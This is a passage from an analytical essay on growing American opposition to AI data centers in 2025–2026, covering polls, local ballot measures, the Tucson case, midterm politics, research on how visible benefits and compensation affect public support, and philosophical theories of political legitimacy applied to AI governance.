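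This may be why heavy users in the Annenberg surveys were nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a data center in their area. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, to 61% in June and July 2026, even though the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country did not change significantly over the same period (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

Local self-interest explains only part of the opposition. In the ABC News poll of October 2026, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that 51% think new data centers are bad for the country and 20% think they are good.

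Only 8% of opponents live near a data center, according to a report that Fortune (2026) covered in June. Most opponents are therefore reacting to what they have heard or what they expect, not to noise near their own homes. The figure does not show that neighbors mind less than other people, since probably few Americans of any opinion live near a data center.

The level of opposition depends on the question. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). TechRadar (2026) describes an August survey in which 75% of registered voters opposed one near their community. That survey showed the same trend, with strong support falling from 13% to 4% in a year.

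Pollsters disagree about how much electricity bills affect support for data centers. E&E News reports that support for a local data center halved when the question said it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. At $25, 48% of people who had been open to one said they would oppose it. But the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) concludes that many Americans care more about what a data center would do to life in their community. Both findings can be true, because a higher bill may put off people who would otherwise agree, while many others object whatever the price.

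Some of these opinions may not be firm. According to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), few people claim to know a lot about data centers. When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers recycle their water, net support rose by 31 points. In a real campaign, opponents would answer with facts of their own, so the effect would probably be smaller.

### How Tucson decided on a data center

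In June 2025 the governing board of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres outside Tucson for a group of data centers called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, also wanted Tucson to annex the land, which would have given the project access to city water. Residents filled public meetings to object to the project's water and electricity use and to the secrecy about which company would use the data centers.

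On August 6 the city council voted unanimously against annexation. Beale kept the site, which remained under county control, and redesigned the project to cool its computers with far less water. In December state regulators approved a contract for the local utility to supply the project's electricity.

Tucson's residents stopped the annexation and changed the water plan, but their council could not undo the county's approval. So a local refusal may change a project without stopping it, because several public bodies each control something a developer needs.

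### The ballot measures of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial developments, including data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Piqua and three other communities there banned data centers outright, while Conneaut and three others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

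The measures differed. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant (2026), *A generative election*. Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large data center companies that want tax breaks. One Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million, so its residents can still approve one. Some of the Illinois questions and the one in New Jersey were only advisory.

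A 40-to-1 result probably overstates how united the country is, because questions are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centers for years. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

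State governments have become involved too. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted more than 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year and proposals for a statewide moratorium in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a ban. New York has since begun a moratorium on the largest new data centers. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) adds that some governments now impose restrictions before a developer proposes a project.

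### How much opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch also counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. The figures come from its first report for 2026, its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) and, for the latest quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Quarter | Projects blocked or delayed | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
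| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | About $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

Opposition affected more than twice as many projects in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but their total value was lower. Opponents may have begun to challenge smaller projects, or a few very large ones may have inflated the 2025 figure. The drop since the first quarter of 2026 does not necessarily mean that opposition is fading, because there is no project to count when a moratorium leads a developer to avoid a county.

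These totals don't measure what the public has prevented, because a delayed project may still open a year later and a blocked one may move to another state. Opposition is also not the only cause of delay. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an estimate that perhaps half of the projects due to start operating in 2026 will be late, and gives trouble getting electricity as a big reason alongside resistance.

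Companies are still building data centers at a record rate. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports figures from the property firm CBRE showing that only 1.4% of data center capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, and that local approval had become a constraint on building, as power already was. The largest American technology companies plan to invest $725 billion this year, most of it in data centers.

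So far, opposition has slowed or moved some construction without stopping the expansion, but that could change. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

### The developers' case

Supporters of data centers argue that they bring a town jobs, investment and property tax revenue. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that President Trump has said communities that oppose data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". An industry spokesman quoted by Pluribus News argues that data centers are essential infrastructure for the whole economy.

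The tax argument for data centers is stronger than the one about permanent jobs. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and its legislature's audit commission studied them in 2024. It found that about 1,500 people may work on a site at the height of construction, but a typical finished data center employs only about 50 full-time workers. In the Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue.

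A county near the top of that range can pay for schools and roads with money it would otherwise have to raise from residents. But residents can hear the generators, and they may not notice the tax increase they avoided. Many governments have also attracted data centers with tax breaks, which reduce the public's gain. By mid-2025 lawmakers were increasingly asking whether those breaks were worth the cost, according to Data Center Watch.

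### What people ask for

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll that the AP-NORC Center conducted in late September 2026 with a random sample of 2,140 American adults. The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

The Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control. About half put that much weight on innovation, and slightly less than half on competition with China.

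A CBS poll from the same month, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. They were hopeful about scientific advances, but most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Many people who use AI also want limits on it. Rutgers found that 59% of Americans favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. By then 72% had used a major AI tool, so at least 31% of adults must have both used AI and favored strict regulation, even if every non-user favored it too. Nearly half of daily users were worried about AI. People can use AI and still want protection from how others use it, just as drivers can support speed limits.

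People's power to refuse AI does not match what they ask for. A town can reject a data center, but it cannot protect truck drivers' jobs from self-driving trucks or keep a model under human control. One driver in rural Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to AI and that he could do nothing to control it.

Most of these demands require legislation, and many people doubt that politicians will handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do so, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

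Some people may therefore vote against data centers because they have no other way to object to AI. The Annenberg trend suggests this is not the main explanation, because opposition to local data centers rose sharply while views of AI stayed flat. It could still explain some of the opposition that existed before the rise.

### AI as a voting issue in the 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after many of their candidates campaigned against technology companies. Democrats aired advertisements against the industry or its data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to the Semafor analysis that Merchant cites. Analysts disagree about whether these attacks affected the result.

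Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win key races, while well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

The polls also look contradictory. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that only 1% of voters in its post-election survey named AI as the thing that drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in another poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (cited in Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

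Most of this difference may come from how the questions were asked. If 56 of 100 voters thought AI mattered a great deal, but 55 of those 56 cared even more about the cost of living, a poll that let people name several major factors would record 56% for AI. A poll that asked for the single most important factor would record 1%. In the actual poll that produced the 56%, more people cited the cost of living, government corruption and the war with Iran than AI.

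Neither poll shows whether AI changed anyone's vote, because a person can care about an issue and still vote for the party she would have supported anyway. Individual races are not much better evidence. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown campaigned heavily against data centers, called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat. But Democrats also won in states where they had not expected to, so Brown might have won without the issue. A political committee that backs AI regulation won all six races it spent money on, but most of the people who voted for its candidates probably preferred Democrats, who had a very good year.

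A more informative test would compare similar districts with and without a disputed data center to see whether the vote shifted further in the districts that had one. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that few people chose a congressional candidate because of AI, but many voters still expect their representatives to act on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

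Some of the discontent may be more about control than about AI itself. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told *Newsweek* that voters felt the world was changing faster and was less and less in their control, and that they questioned who would benefit. He said they were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

### What the industry says about permission

According to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the data center industry was mistaken to assume that public opinion was not a critical resource in the way that land, water and electricity are. The monitor treats public support as something the United States needs in order to lead in AI.

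At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the industry would quickly lose the "social permission" to use scarce energy for AI unless the technology improved things like health, education, public services and the competitiveness of businesses large and small.

Nadella's argument appeals to output legitimacy, since it makes permission depend on results that reach many people. It also gives Microsoft a reason to promote wider use of its own products, though that does not make it wrong. But the evidence from data centers suggests that good results would not be enough. Someone whose hospital uses AI well gains nothing extra from living next to a data center, and the Wisconsin voters asked for a say before construction starts, whatever the results.

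## Whether sharing benefits, or making them visible, has won support

Nadella's warning about social permission rests on an old assumption that people will support something that benefits them. Governments and companies have acted on this assumption before by giving tax breaks, compensating workers who lost their jobs to imports and paying people who live near wind farms. Genetically modified food is a contrasting case, because most Europeans saw no benefit in it.

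### Benefits that people do not credit

Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analyzed a 2008 survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Americans, plus extra samples of young people and low-income households. Interviewers first asked whether respondents had ever used a government social program, and 57% said no. Later they asked about 21 federal programs by name. Of the people who had said no, about 95% had used at least one of these programs, and on average they had used nearly four.

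People's answers depended heavily on how the benefit had reached them.

| Program | How the benefit arrives | Users who said they had never used a government social program |
|---|---|---|
| College savings accounts | Lower taxes | 64% |
| Employer health insurance | Untaxed benefit from an employer | 64% |
| Mortgage interest deduction | Lower taxes | 60% |
| Student loans | Subsidized loan | 53% |
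| Social Security (retirement and survivors) | Payment from the government | 44% |
| Medicare | Public health insurance, sometimes through a private insurer | 40% |
| Food stamps | Aid that people must apply for and keep renewing | 25% |

Mettler (2010), in *Reconstituting the Submerged State*, uses the term "submerged state" for federal policies that subsidize private activity through means such as the mortgage interest deduction, and argues that most citizens know little about them. A homeowner who claims the deduction simply pays less tax, while people on food stamps deal with officials repeatedly. Income alone does not explain why people overlook these benefits, since 47% of those who had claimed the earned income tax credit, which is limited to people with low or moderate earnings, said they had never used a government program.

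The survey tests crediting more than noticing. The homeowner fills in the tax form herself, so she probably knows she saves money, but she may not think of the saving as help from the government. The survey is also an imperfect test of crediting, because many Americans take "government social program" to mean welfare. Mettler and Koch estimate that, among people with the same history of program use, an extreme conservative had a 31% chance of answering yes and an extreme liberal had a 54% chance. Some of those who said no presumably knew the government had helped them but disliked the label.

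People who recognized the government's help were modestly more supportive of it. Those who said they had used a program were more likely to favor government health insurance and to oppose privatizing Social Security. Both links weakened when Mettler and Koch controlled for ideology and party, and a third link, to support for guaranteed health insurance even if taxes rose, was no longer significant. Liberals are more likely both to say they have used programs and to support them, so recognition by itself may add only a little support.

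People who type a question into a chatbot can credit AI for the help more easily than they can credit the government for a tax deduction. AI that works inside another service is more like the submerged state. If an insurer pays a claim a week sooner because AI software read the documents, the customer sees only the insurer's name on the payment.

### When people learn who benefits

In *Why Americans Can't See Government*, Mettler recommends better communication and better policy design as remedies. She points out that the Obama administration gave the middle class new benefits in 2009 and 2010, but most Americans did not notice because most of the help came through hidden programs.

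In February 2008 she and a colleague ran an online experiment with 526 adults to test how information affects support for tax breaks. They asked people to rate three tax breaks from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly favor), gave them some facts and asked again. One randomly chosen group read only what each tax break does. Another also learned which income groups gain most from it.

A plain description raised average support for the mortgage deduction by 0.26 points. But when people also learned that most of the money goes to people with the highest incomes, support fell by 0.72 points. Opposition among low-income people rose from 7% to 58%, while high-income people hardly changed their minds. Support for the earned income tax credit rose slightly, even among the well-off, when people learned that it mainly helps those with lower incomes.

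The experiment tests whether noticing a benefit leads people to support it, and suggests that this is more likely when the benefit does not go mainly to those who are already better off. Publicity about AI could backfire in the same way. If a campaign announces that AI saves Americans time, a waiter may well ask whose time it saves. Computer staff currently save nearly five times as large a share of their hours as food-service workers do. One weakness of the comparison is that a tax break for the rich leaves other taxpayers with more to pay, whereas an hour that a programmer saves takes nothing directly from the waiter.

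A hidden benefit can be more popular than a visible one. In a survey experiment reported in *Perceptions of Taxing and Spending*, Clarke and Fox (2015) found that people strongly prefer a tax credit to a direct payment with the same economic effect, and think the tax credit costs less. A government that sends checks may therefore get more recognition for its help but find it harder to win approval for the policy.

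People also want a benefit to do what its supporters promise. *Costly Regressive and Ineffective* (2018) describes another experiment on the mortgage deduction, in which support was lowest when people learned that the deduction is not an effective way to increase American homeownership. By the same logic, a hospital that promises shorter waits from AI and doesn't deliver them could lose more support than one that never mentioned AI.

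### Winners who reward the government instead

A benefit may affect people's politics even if they never work out where it came from. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll studied about 61,000 British workers between 1997 and 2017. For each industry and year, they calculated the value of computers, software and communications equipment per employee. They then compared each worker across the years he or she spent in the same industry, so fixed traits such as personality or family background cannot explain the results.

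When an industry's digital equipment grew by £1,000 per worker, graduates' pay rose by about £0.40 an hour, and the pay of workers without qualifications fell by about £0.16. Graduates also became about 1.5 percentage points more likely to support whichever party was in government. Their turnout and support for the Conservatives each rose by about 0.6 points. From 2013 onward, workers without qualifications seem to have moved toward the right-wing populist party UKIP, although that estimate is very imprecise.

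These political effects are small, but the evidence that technology caused them is fairly good. Investment in other kinds of equipment had no such effects, so graduates were probably not just responding to a thriving industry. The main results also held when Gallego and colleagues used American investment in the same industry to predict British investment, which removes most of the influence of British politics on what companies bought.

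The study tests whether receiving a benefit changes political behavior, but does not measure whether workers noticed the benefit or credited the technology. Gallego and colleagues point out that an improved situation can affect workers' choice of party even if they don't connect it with digitalization. Workers who benefited rewarded the government with their votes, but the study did not measure whether they wanted more digitalization. A governing party could similarly gain votes from AI while public opinion of AI stayed as low as it is now.

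People who gain from a technology may also become less willing to share the benefits. Graduates in digitalizing industries grew less favorable to state intervention in the economy. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, by contrast, people who had just used ChatGPT became more favorable to government help with retraining. The finding on graduates is the better guide to how people behave once they are used to a gain, because it follows twenty years of rising pay rather than half an hour with a chatbot.

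Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that British graduates gained through their wages, whereas the Danish records showed no measurable effect of chatbots on pay by the end of 2024. If higher pay changed the graduates' views, AI cannot yet have changed most of its users' views in the same way.

### A product with no visible benefit

The companies behind genetically modified (GM) crops promised farmers higher yields and lower pesticide costs, but European shoppers saw little benefit for themselves. In group discussions in ten countries, people asked why anyone would change food that was already good and plentiful. They were generally positive about medical uses of the same technology, which they thought could relieve pain and cure illness.

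Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) tested this explanation in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, using a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They sorted respondents who had a clear opinion by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed risks to future generations.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of this group who would encourage it |
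|---|---|---|
| Risk but no benefit | 62% | 17% |
| Both risk and benefit | 18% | 52% |
| Benefit but no risk | 14% | 81% |
| Neither | 6% | 27% |

Overall, about 33% of these respondents would encourage GM food. The largest group sees a risk but no benefit. If everyone in it came to see a benefit as well, and then supported GM food as often as other people who see both, overall support would rise to about 55%. If they instead stopped seeing a risk but still saw no benefit, it would rise only to about 39%. Experts who tried to win support by reassuring people about safety were therefore probably addressing the smaller obstacle.

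This calculation assumes that people's views of risk and benefit determine their support. But their support can also shape those views. Someone who distrusts the companies may call GM food risky and useless because she is already against it. Gaskell and colleagues found that trust, knowledge of biology and general optimism about technology were all related to support, but perceived risk and benefit still mattered when they took these into account.

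They also found that risk matters more to people who see a benefit. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food would bring benefits, predicted support was about 0.7 points lower for those who saw the most risk than for those who saw the least. The difference was only about 0.3 points among people who saw no benefit. Someone who thinks a product is pointless has little reason to weigh its dangers carefully. If people judge AI similarly, wider benefits would raise support but also make that support depend more on safety.

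The survey asked about benefits to "many people", so it tests whether people support a technology they think is good for society more than whether they support one that benefits them personally. Americans were more likely than Europeans to call GM food useful (69% versus 46%). Gaskell and colleagues think this may help explain why opinion on the two continents differed so much.

AI today is in a different position from GM food in 1999, because people can use it themselves and many find it helpful. It is closer to the mobile phone, which Gaskell and colleagues give as a counterexample. People heard frequent warnings that phones might damage the brain but bought them anyway because they were useful. The GM comparison fits best for people in hands-on jobs, who hear about AI's risks and get little from it at work. They also can't avoid AI by choosing not to buy it, as people could with phones,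 because an employer or a bank may use it on them.

### Compensating the people who lose

When a change benefits some people and hurts others, governments have tried to keep the support of those it hurts by partly compensating them. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to give retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs because of trade.

Some evidence suggests that this aid softened the political reaction. In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) used eight years of data on individual workplaces to compare job losses with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters punished the president more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. But Margalit found that the punishment between 2000 and 2004 was milder in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for aid.

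Aid may also reduce opposition to trade itself. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* compares American counties and finds that, after accounting for how hard trade had hit them, those with a history of successful applications for aid made fewer demands for protection from imports. Successful applications also helped Democratic candidates. Aid seems to influence politicians too. Lake and Millimet (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability*, examined votes in Congress on eleven free trade agreements between 2003 and 2011 and found that expected aid modestly increased support.

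But compensation can lose a government votes. In *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, Kim and Gulotty (2024) found that aid hurt incumbents in regions that trade had harmed only lightly. They studied the years 1990 to 2007, using differences in access to aid that arose from how officials ran the program. Their explanation is that aid also alerts voters to the harm. If one county loses 2,000 jobs to imports and another loses 20, people in the first will already know about the losses. In the second, most voters may first hear of the problem when the government announces aid, and many more people will worry than will receive any money.

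Compensation may also arrive too late or be the wrong remedy. In 2009 officials took an average of 153 days to process applications for trade aid, although the legal limit was 40. According to studies that Melnick cites in a paper on globalization, people who lose from international trade no longer find compensation sufficient and would rather have less trade.

All these studies test the last step, from aid to political support, and none measures whether the workers noticed the aid or credited anyone with it. Their results differ partly because they measure different outcomes. Votes for president, demands for tariffs and votes in Congress need not move together. Findings also conflict on where aid backfires. Kim and Gulotty found that aid hurt incumbents in lightly hit regions, but a 2019 analysis of the same program found that approving more applications reduced support for Democratic candidates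 in areas that import competition had hit hard.

AI makes this kind of compensation harder to design. An official can investigate whether a factory closed because of imports. But AI's effect on young workers, if it has one, seems to come mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and nobody can certify that a graduate would have been offered a job. A large national program would also reach many places where few people have lost work to AI. Kim and Gulotty's result suggests that voters there could take the program as a warning about losing work to AI.

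### Payments and shares near wind farms

Wind farms pose much the same problem as data centers, because neighbors live with the noise and the view while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. Developers have offered neighbors money, and some communities have become owners of wind farms.

Community ownership has the more encouraging record. A 2010 study by Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared residents of Gigha, a Scottish island whose community owns its turbines, with people on nearby Kintyre, where companies own the wind farms. Both groups generally favored wind power, but the islanders favored it more. The comparison is an imperfect test of whether sharing a benefit builds support for its source, because the islanders had also chosen to build their turbines. Their support may come as much from making that decision as from the income.

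To spread ownership, Denmark passed a law requiring developers, from 2009, to offer people living nearby at least a fifth of the shares in a new wind project. Marie Leer Jørgensen and colleagues studied Danish projects and found that this scheme and other forms of compensation had done little to win acceptance, and that some residents saw the money as a bribe. The scheme also helped only residents with savings, because they had to buy the shares.

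Offering people money can sharply reduce their support. In a 1993 Swiss survey, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a community that was a possible site for nuclear waste whether they would accept it, and about 51% said yes. When the question added that the national parliament had decided to compensate every resident, only about 25% said yes. Some of those who changed their answer had probably been willing to accept the site as a duty to the country, but saw the decision differently when it meant accepting the site in exchange for money.

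That explanation may apply less to data centers. Few people probably feel a civic duty to host a private company's building, so a payment would destroy less goodwill. It could still look like a bribe, especially if the developer keeps its customer's name secret, as happened near Tucson, or makes the offer before residents have had a say.

### Proposals for spreading AI's gains

Proposals for sharing AI's gains more widely include better training and access at work, better public services, shorter working hours, and public funds that would own part of the industry and perhaps pay a dividend. Earlier reforms give reason for modest expectations. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* argues that whether a reform changes politics depends on how the policy works, but also on the aims of politicians and interest groups and on the wider political climate.

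**Training and workplace access** would create the benefit that people could most easily attribute to AI, since they know when they are using a chatbot. They would mainly help clerks and others whose work suits AI but who face barriers to using it. A care worker with few tasks suited to AI would notice almost no benefit.

In a British experiment, people assigned to use ChatGPT for a few tasks thought better of AI straight afterward, so access can improve opinion at least briefly. In a Danish experiment, telling workers how much time ChatGPT could save them changed their beliefs but not how much they used it, so an information campaign is unlikely to be enough. The obvious next trial would give training to some randomly chosen workplaces before others and measure support for AI a year later. It should also test whether people who work faster feel less secure in their jobs.

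**Better public services** could reach everyone, including people who never use AI. Of the proposals, this one also most resembles the submerged state. A patient may notice that she waited two weeks for a scan instead of six, but she will probably credit the hospital rather than AI. The British evidence on digitalization suggests that the government of the day might also gain some support.

Trials so far have mostly measured what AI does for staff. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That result does not show whether the public got faster answers. To test whether making benefits visible wins support, a hospital could shorten waits with AI, tell a random half of its patients that AI was the reason, and compare the two groups' opinions. Telling patients might not increase support,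 since some would rather not have software involved in their care.

**Shorter hours** would be a very visible benefit. In 2022, 61 British companies with about 2,900 employees tried a shorter working week for six months without cutting pay, and 56 decided to continue. A later study of 141 organizations in six countries found that burnout fell and job satisfaction rose compared with companies that had kept their usual hours. The organizations had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could most easily make the change.

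These trials show that workers notice and value the time off, but the trials did not test whether AI can save enough time to make it possible, or whether workers would credit AI for it. A day off each week is 20% of working time, about nine times what American workers on average report saving with AI. Even computer staff save only about a fifth of a day's work each week. Employees would be more likely to credit AI if their employer openly linked the shorter hours to it, for example by agreeing to cut an hour from the week for every hour that AI saves. If nurses and bus drivers worked fewer hours, new staff would have to cover the rest, and somebody would have to move money from the jobs where AI saves more to pay for them.

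**Public wealth funds and dividends** could benefit people in every occupation. Alaska set up a fund from its oil revenue in 1976 and since 1982 has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually $1,000 or more in recent years. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, 83% said no. Alaskans clearly notice the dividend and want to keep it, but the vote does not show that receiving it makes them favor more drilling.

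How the money reaches people matters here as much as it did for tax breaks. Norway also has a large oil fund but uses it to help pay for the national budget, so Norwegians receive their share through services such as schools and hospitals and may find it harder to trace. A dividend would be easier to see if it were large enough. If an American AI fund held $1 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million people would get roughly $118 a year, or a little over $2 a week.

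Carbon taxes provide a closer test of whether dividends win support for something unpopular. In 2019 Canada began returning most of its carbon tax revenue to households, at first as a credit on their annual tax returns. Switzerland returns part of its carbon tax revenue through lower health insurance bills. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people in both countries and found that many did not know about the rebates or underestimated them. When the researchers told some respondents how much they actually received, support for the tax rose modestly in Switzerland, but in Canada the information may have reduced it, particularly among Conservative voters. Party loyalty shaped people's views of the rebate more than the amount did.

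An AI dividend doesn't have to come with a tax that people pay when they buy fuel, and people would probably notice a separate payment more easily than a credit on a tax return. But noticing the money might not change their opinion of AI. Canadians who learned how much they received did not become more supportive of the carbon tax, and American opinion of AI has already begun to divide by party.

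## Whether legitimate AI governance needs benefits that more people can see

People who want AI's gains spread more widely often add that the public will not accept the technology otherwise. In full, their argument has four steps:

1. AI governance is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it.
2. People accept it only if they see a benefit.
3. People in some occupations and places see far more benefit than others do.
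4. So AI governance will lack legitimacy until more people see benefits.

"Governance" here means the laws, regulators and company rules that settle how people build and use AI.

Premise 3 has the best support. American computer workers report that AI saves them nearly five times the share of work hours that food-service workers report, although some people who save little time at work find AI useful at home. Premise 2 has much weaker support. Seeing a benefit can make people somewhat more favorable toward whatever provides it, but many people who benefit from AI still object to it, and some people approve of it without benefiting.

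How much this matters depends on how many people have to accept the rules. If premise 1 requires everyone to accept them, a single care worker who rejects them makes them illegitimate, and no government could pass that test on any subject. If a majority is enough, the rules can be legitimate even though most people see no benefit. For example, if 40% of the public see a benefit and accept the rules, and a third of the other 60% accept them because they trust their parliament, 60% accept them in total.

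The argument also conflates AI with its governance. People can benefit from rules on AI without benefiting from the technology. A cleaner with no use for a chatbot, for example, may welcome a law that stops landlords from rejecting tenants by software. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, respondents rated even the less popular kinds of AI regulation above the midpoint of the scale. Occupation was not significantly linked to support for regulation, so people in the jobs that AI helps least seem about as willing as anyone else to have it governed.

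Premise 1 is true almost by definition if legitimacy is meant descriptively, because descriptive legitimacy consists of acceptance. Philosophers disagree about whether normative legitimacy requires acceptance, and about how benefits relate to it.

### Why a useful service has no right to your custom

The strictest view is that legitimacy depends on actual consent. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, defines a state's legitimacy as a right with three parts: only the state may impose binding duties on its subjects, they must obey those duties, and the state may use force against those who don't. He compares the state with a business, which may be efficient, generous and good to its willing customers but still has no right to sign you up and send you a bill. A neighbor who does you a favor you didn't ask for doesn't gain the right to order you about either.

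On this view, premise 2 is about the wrong thing, because a visible benefit gives people a reason to consent, but they have not consented until they do something that counts as agreeing. Legitimacy can also differ from person to person, so a regulator could have authority over a programmer who agreed to its rules but not over a neighbor who didn't.

Benefits still have two smaller roles. Simmons reads Locke as holding that consent binds people only if the arrangement is morally acceptable and a good bargain, so people cannot bind themselves to a regime that leaves them worse off than they would be without a state. Simmons also allows that people who benefit substantially from a just state may come to owe it something through that relationship. People in a dangerous inner-city area that the state largely ignores owe it no more than foreigners do. A town that bears the burdens of AI and gets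 little in return could make a similar complaint.

Kant thought people have a duty to live under common laws, because nobody's rights are secure without them. Simmons replies that a person who respects her neighbors' rights and merely declines to join their state hardly threatens them. His reply would not help a company that trains a dangerous model, since the company is exposing its neighbors to harm. Simmons also holds that everyone has a duty not to harm others, whether or not they have consented to anything, so a consent theorist could support restraining the company.

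This theory's standard is so demanding that Simmons himself concludes that existing states lack legitimate authority over most of their citizens. If he is right, AI law lacks legitimate authority over most people, as traffic law does, and no amount of shared benefit would give it that authority. Anyone who thinks that some governments are legitimate needs a less demanding standard.

### Reasons that other people could accept

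The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes one standard of legitimacy, under which a law's defenders must be able to offer reasons that people with different beliefs could accept. The law does not need everyone's agreement, but it is not enough for the law to be correct.

In the best-known version, from *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997), officials exercise power properly only when they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept them. Those citizens must be able to accept the reasons as free and equal people, "not as dominated or manipulated" or under pressure from an inferior position. A person can understand a reason without being able to accept it in this way. Michael Servetus, whom the Protestant authorities of Geneva burned for heresy in 1553, could understand why John Calvin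 wanted him dead, but he could not reasonably have accepted that reason as Calvin's equal.

Suppose a minister tells truck drivers that self-driving trucks will eliminate their jobs but make deliveries cheaper for everybody else. The drivers will understand this. If she adds that the law will pay for their retraining, protect their pensions and give the same help to anyone in their position, a driver might accept these terms as fair, even though he would still prefer to keep his job. Rawls expects reasonable people to accept fair terms even when they lose something in a particular case. A law can therefore be legitimate without benefiting every occupation, and the majority's decision binds people who voted against it.

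Rawls applies the test only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and only to judges, officials and candidates for office, so it does not cover a company deciding what its chatbot will refuse to do. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, has argued for extending such standards to AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, since they will not agree on which morality is true. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that AI now helps to run society's basic institutions, and that where it does, its use must be publicly justifiable and take particular account of the people who are worst off.

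Rawls also thought that citizens should be able to see that the system is fair, rather than that they gain from it themselves. In the same essay, which the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005) reprints, he says that conflicts between classes and occupations need not arise, or not so forcefully, once citizens accept reasonable principles of justice and "know, or reasonably believe" that their institutions meet them. A programmer can save five hours a week without learning whether the system is fair, and a cleaner who saves no time can still see whether the law protects her if her employer replaces her.

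### Authority that serves people who may not notice

Joseph Raz's account relies the most on benefits and the least on whether people can see them. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if following its directives helps her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than deciding for herself would. Philosophers call this the normal justification thesis. For example, most patients cannot test a drug themselves, so they do better by relying on a competent regulator, whether or not they have heard of it.

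Raz's idea of service is broader than personal gain, because people also have reasons to treat others well. A rule that stops a hospital clerk from pasting patients' records into an insecure chatbot slows her work. It still serves her in Raz's sense, because it helps her meet her duty to protect patients when she might misjudge the risk. A survey asking whether AI rules had made her life easier would miss this benefit.

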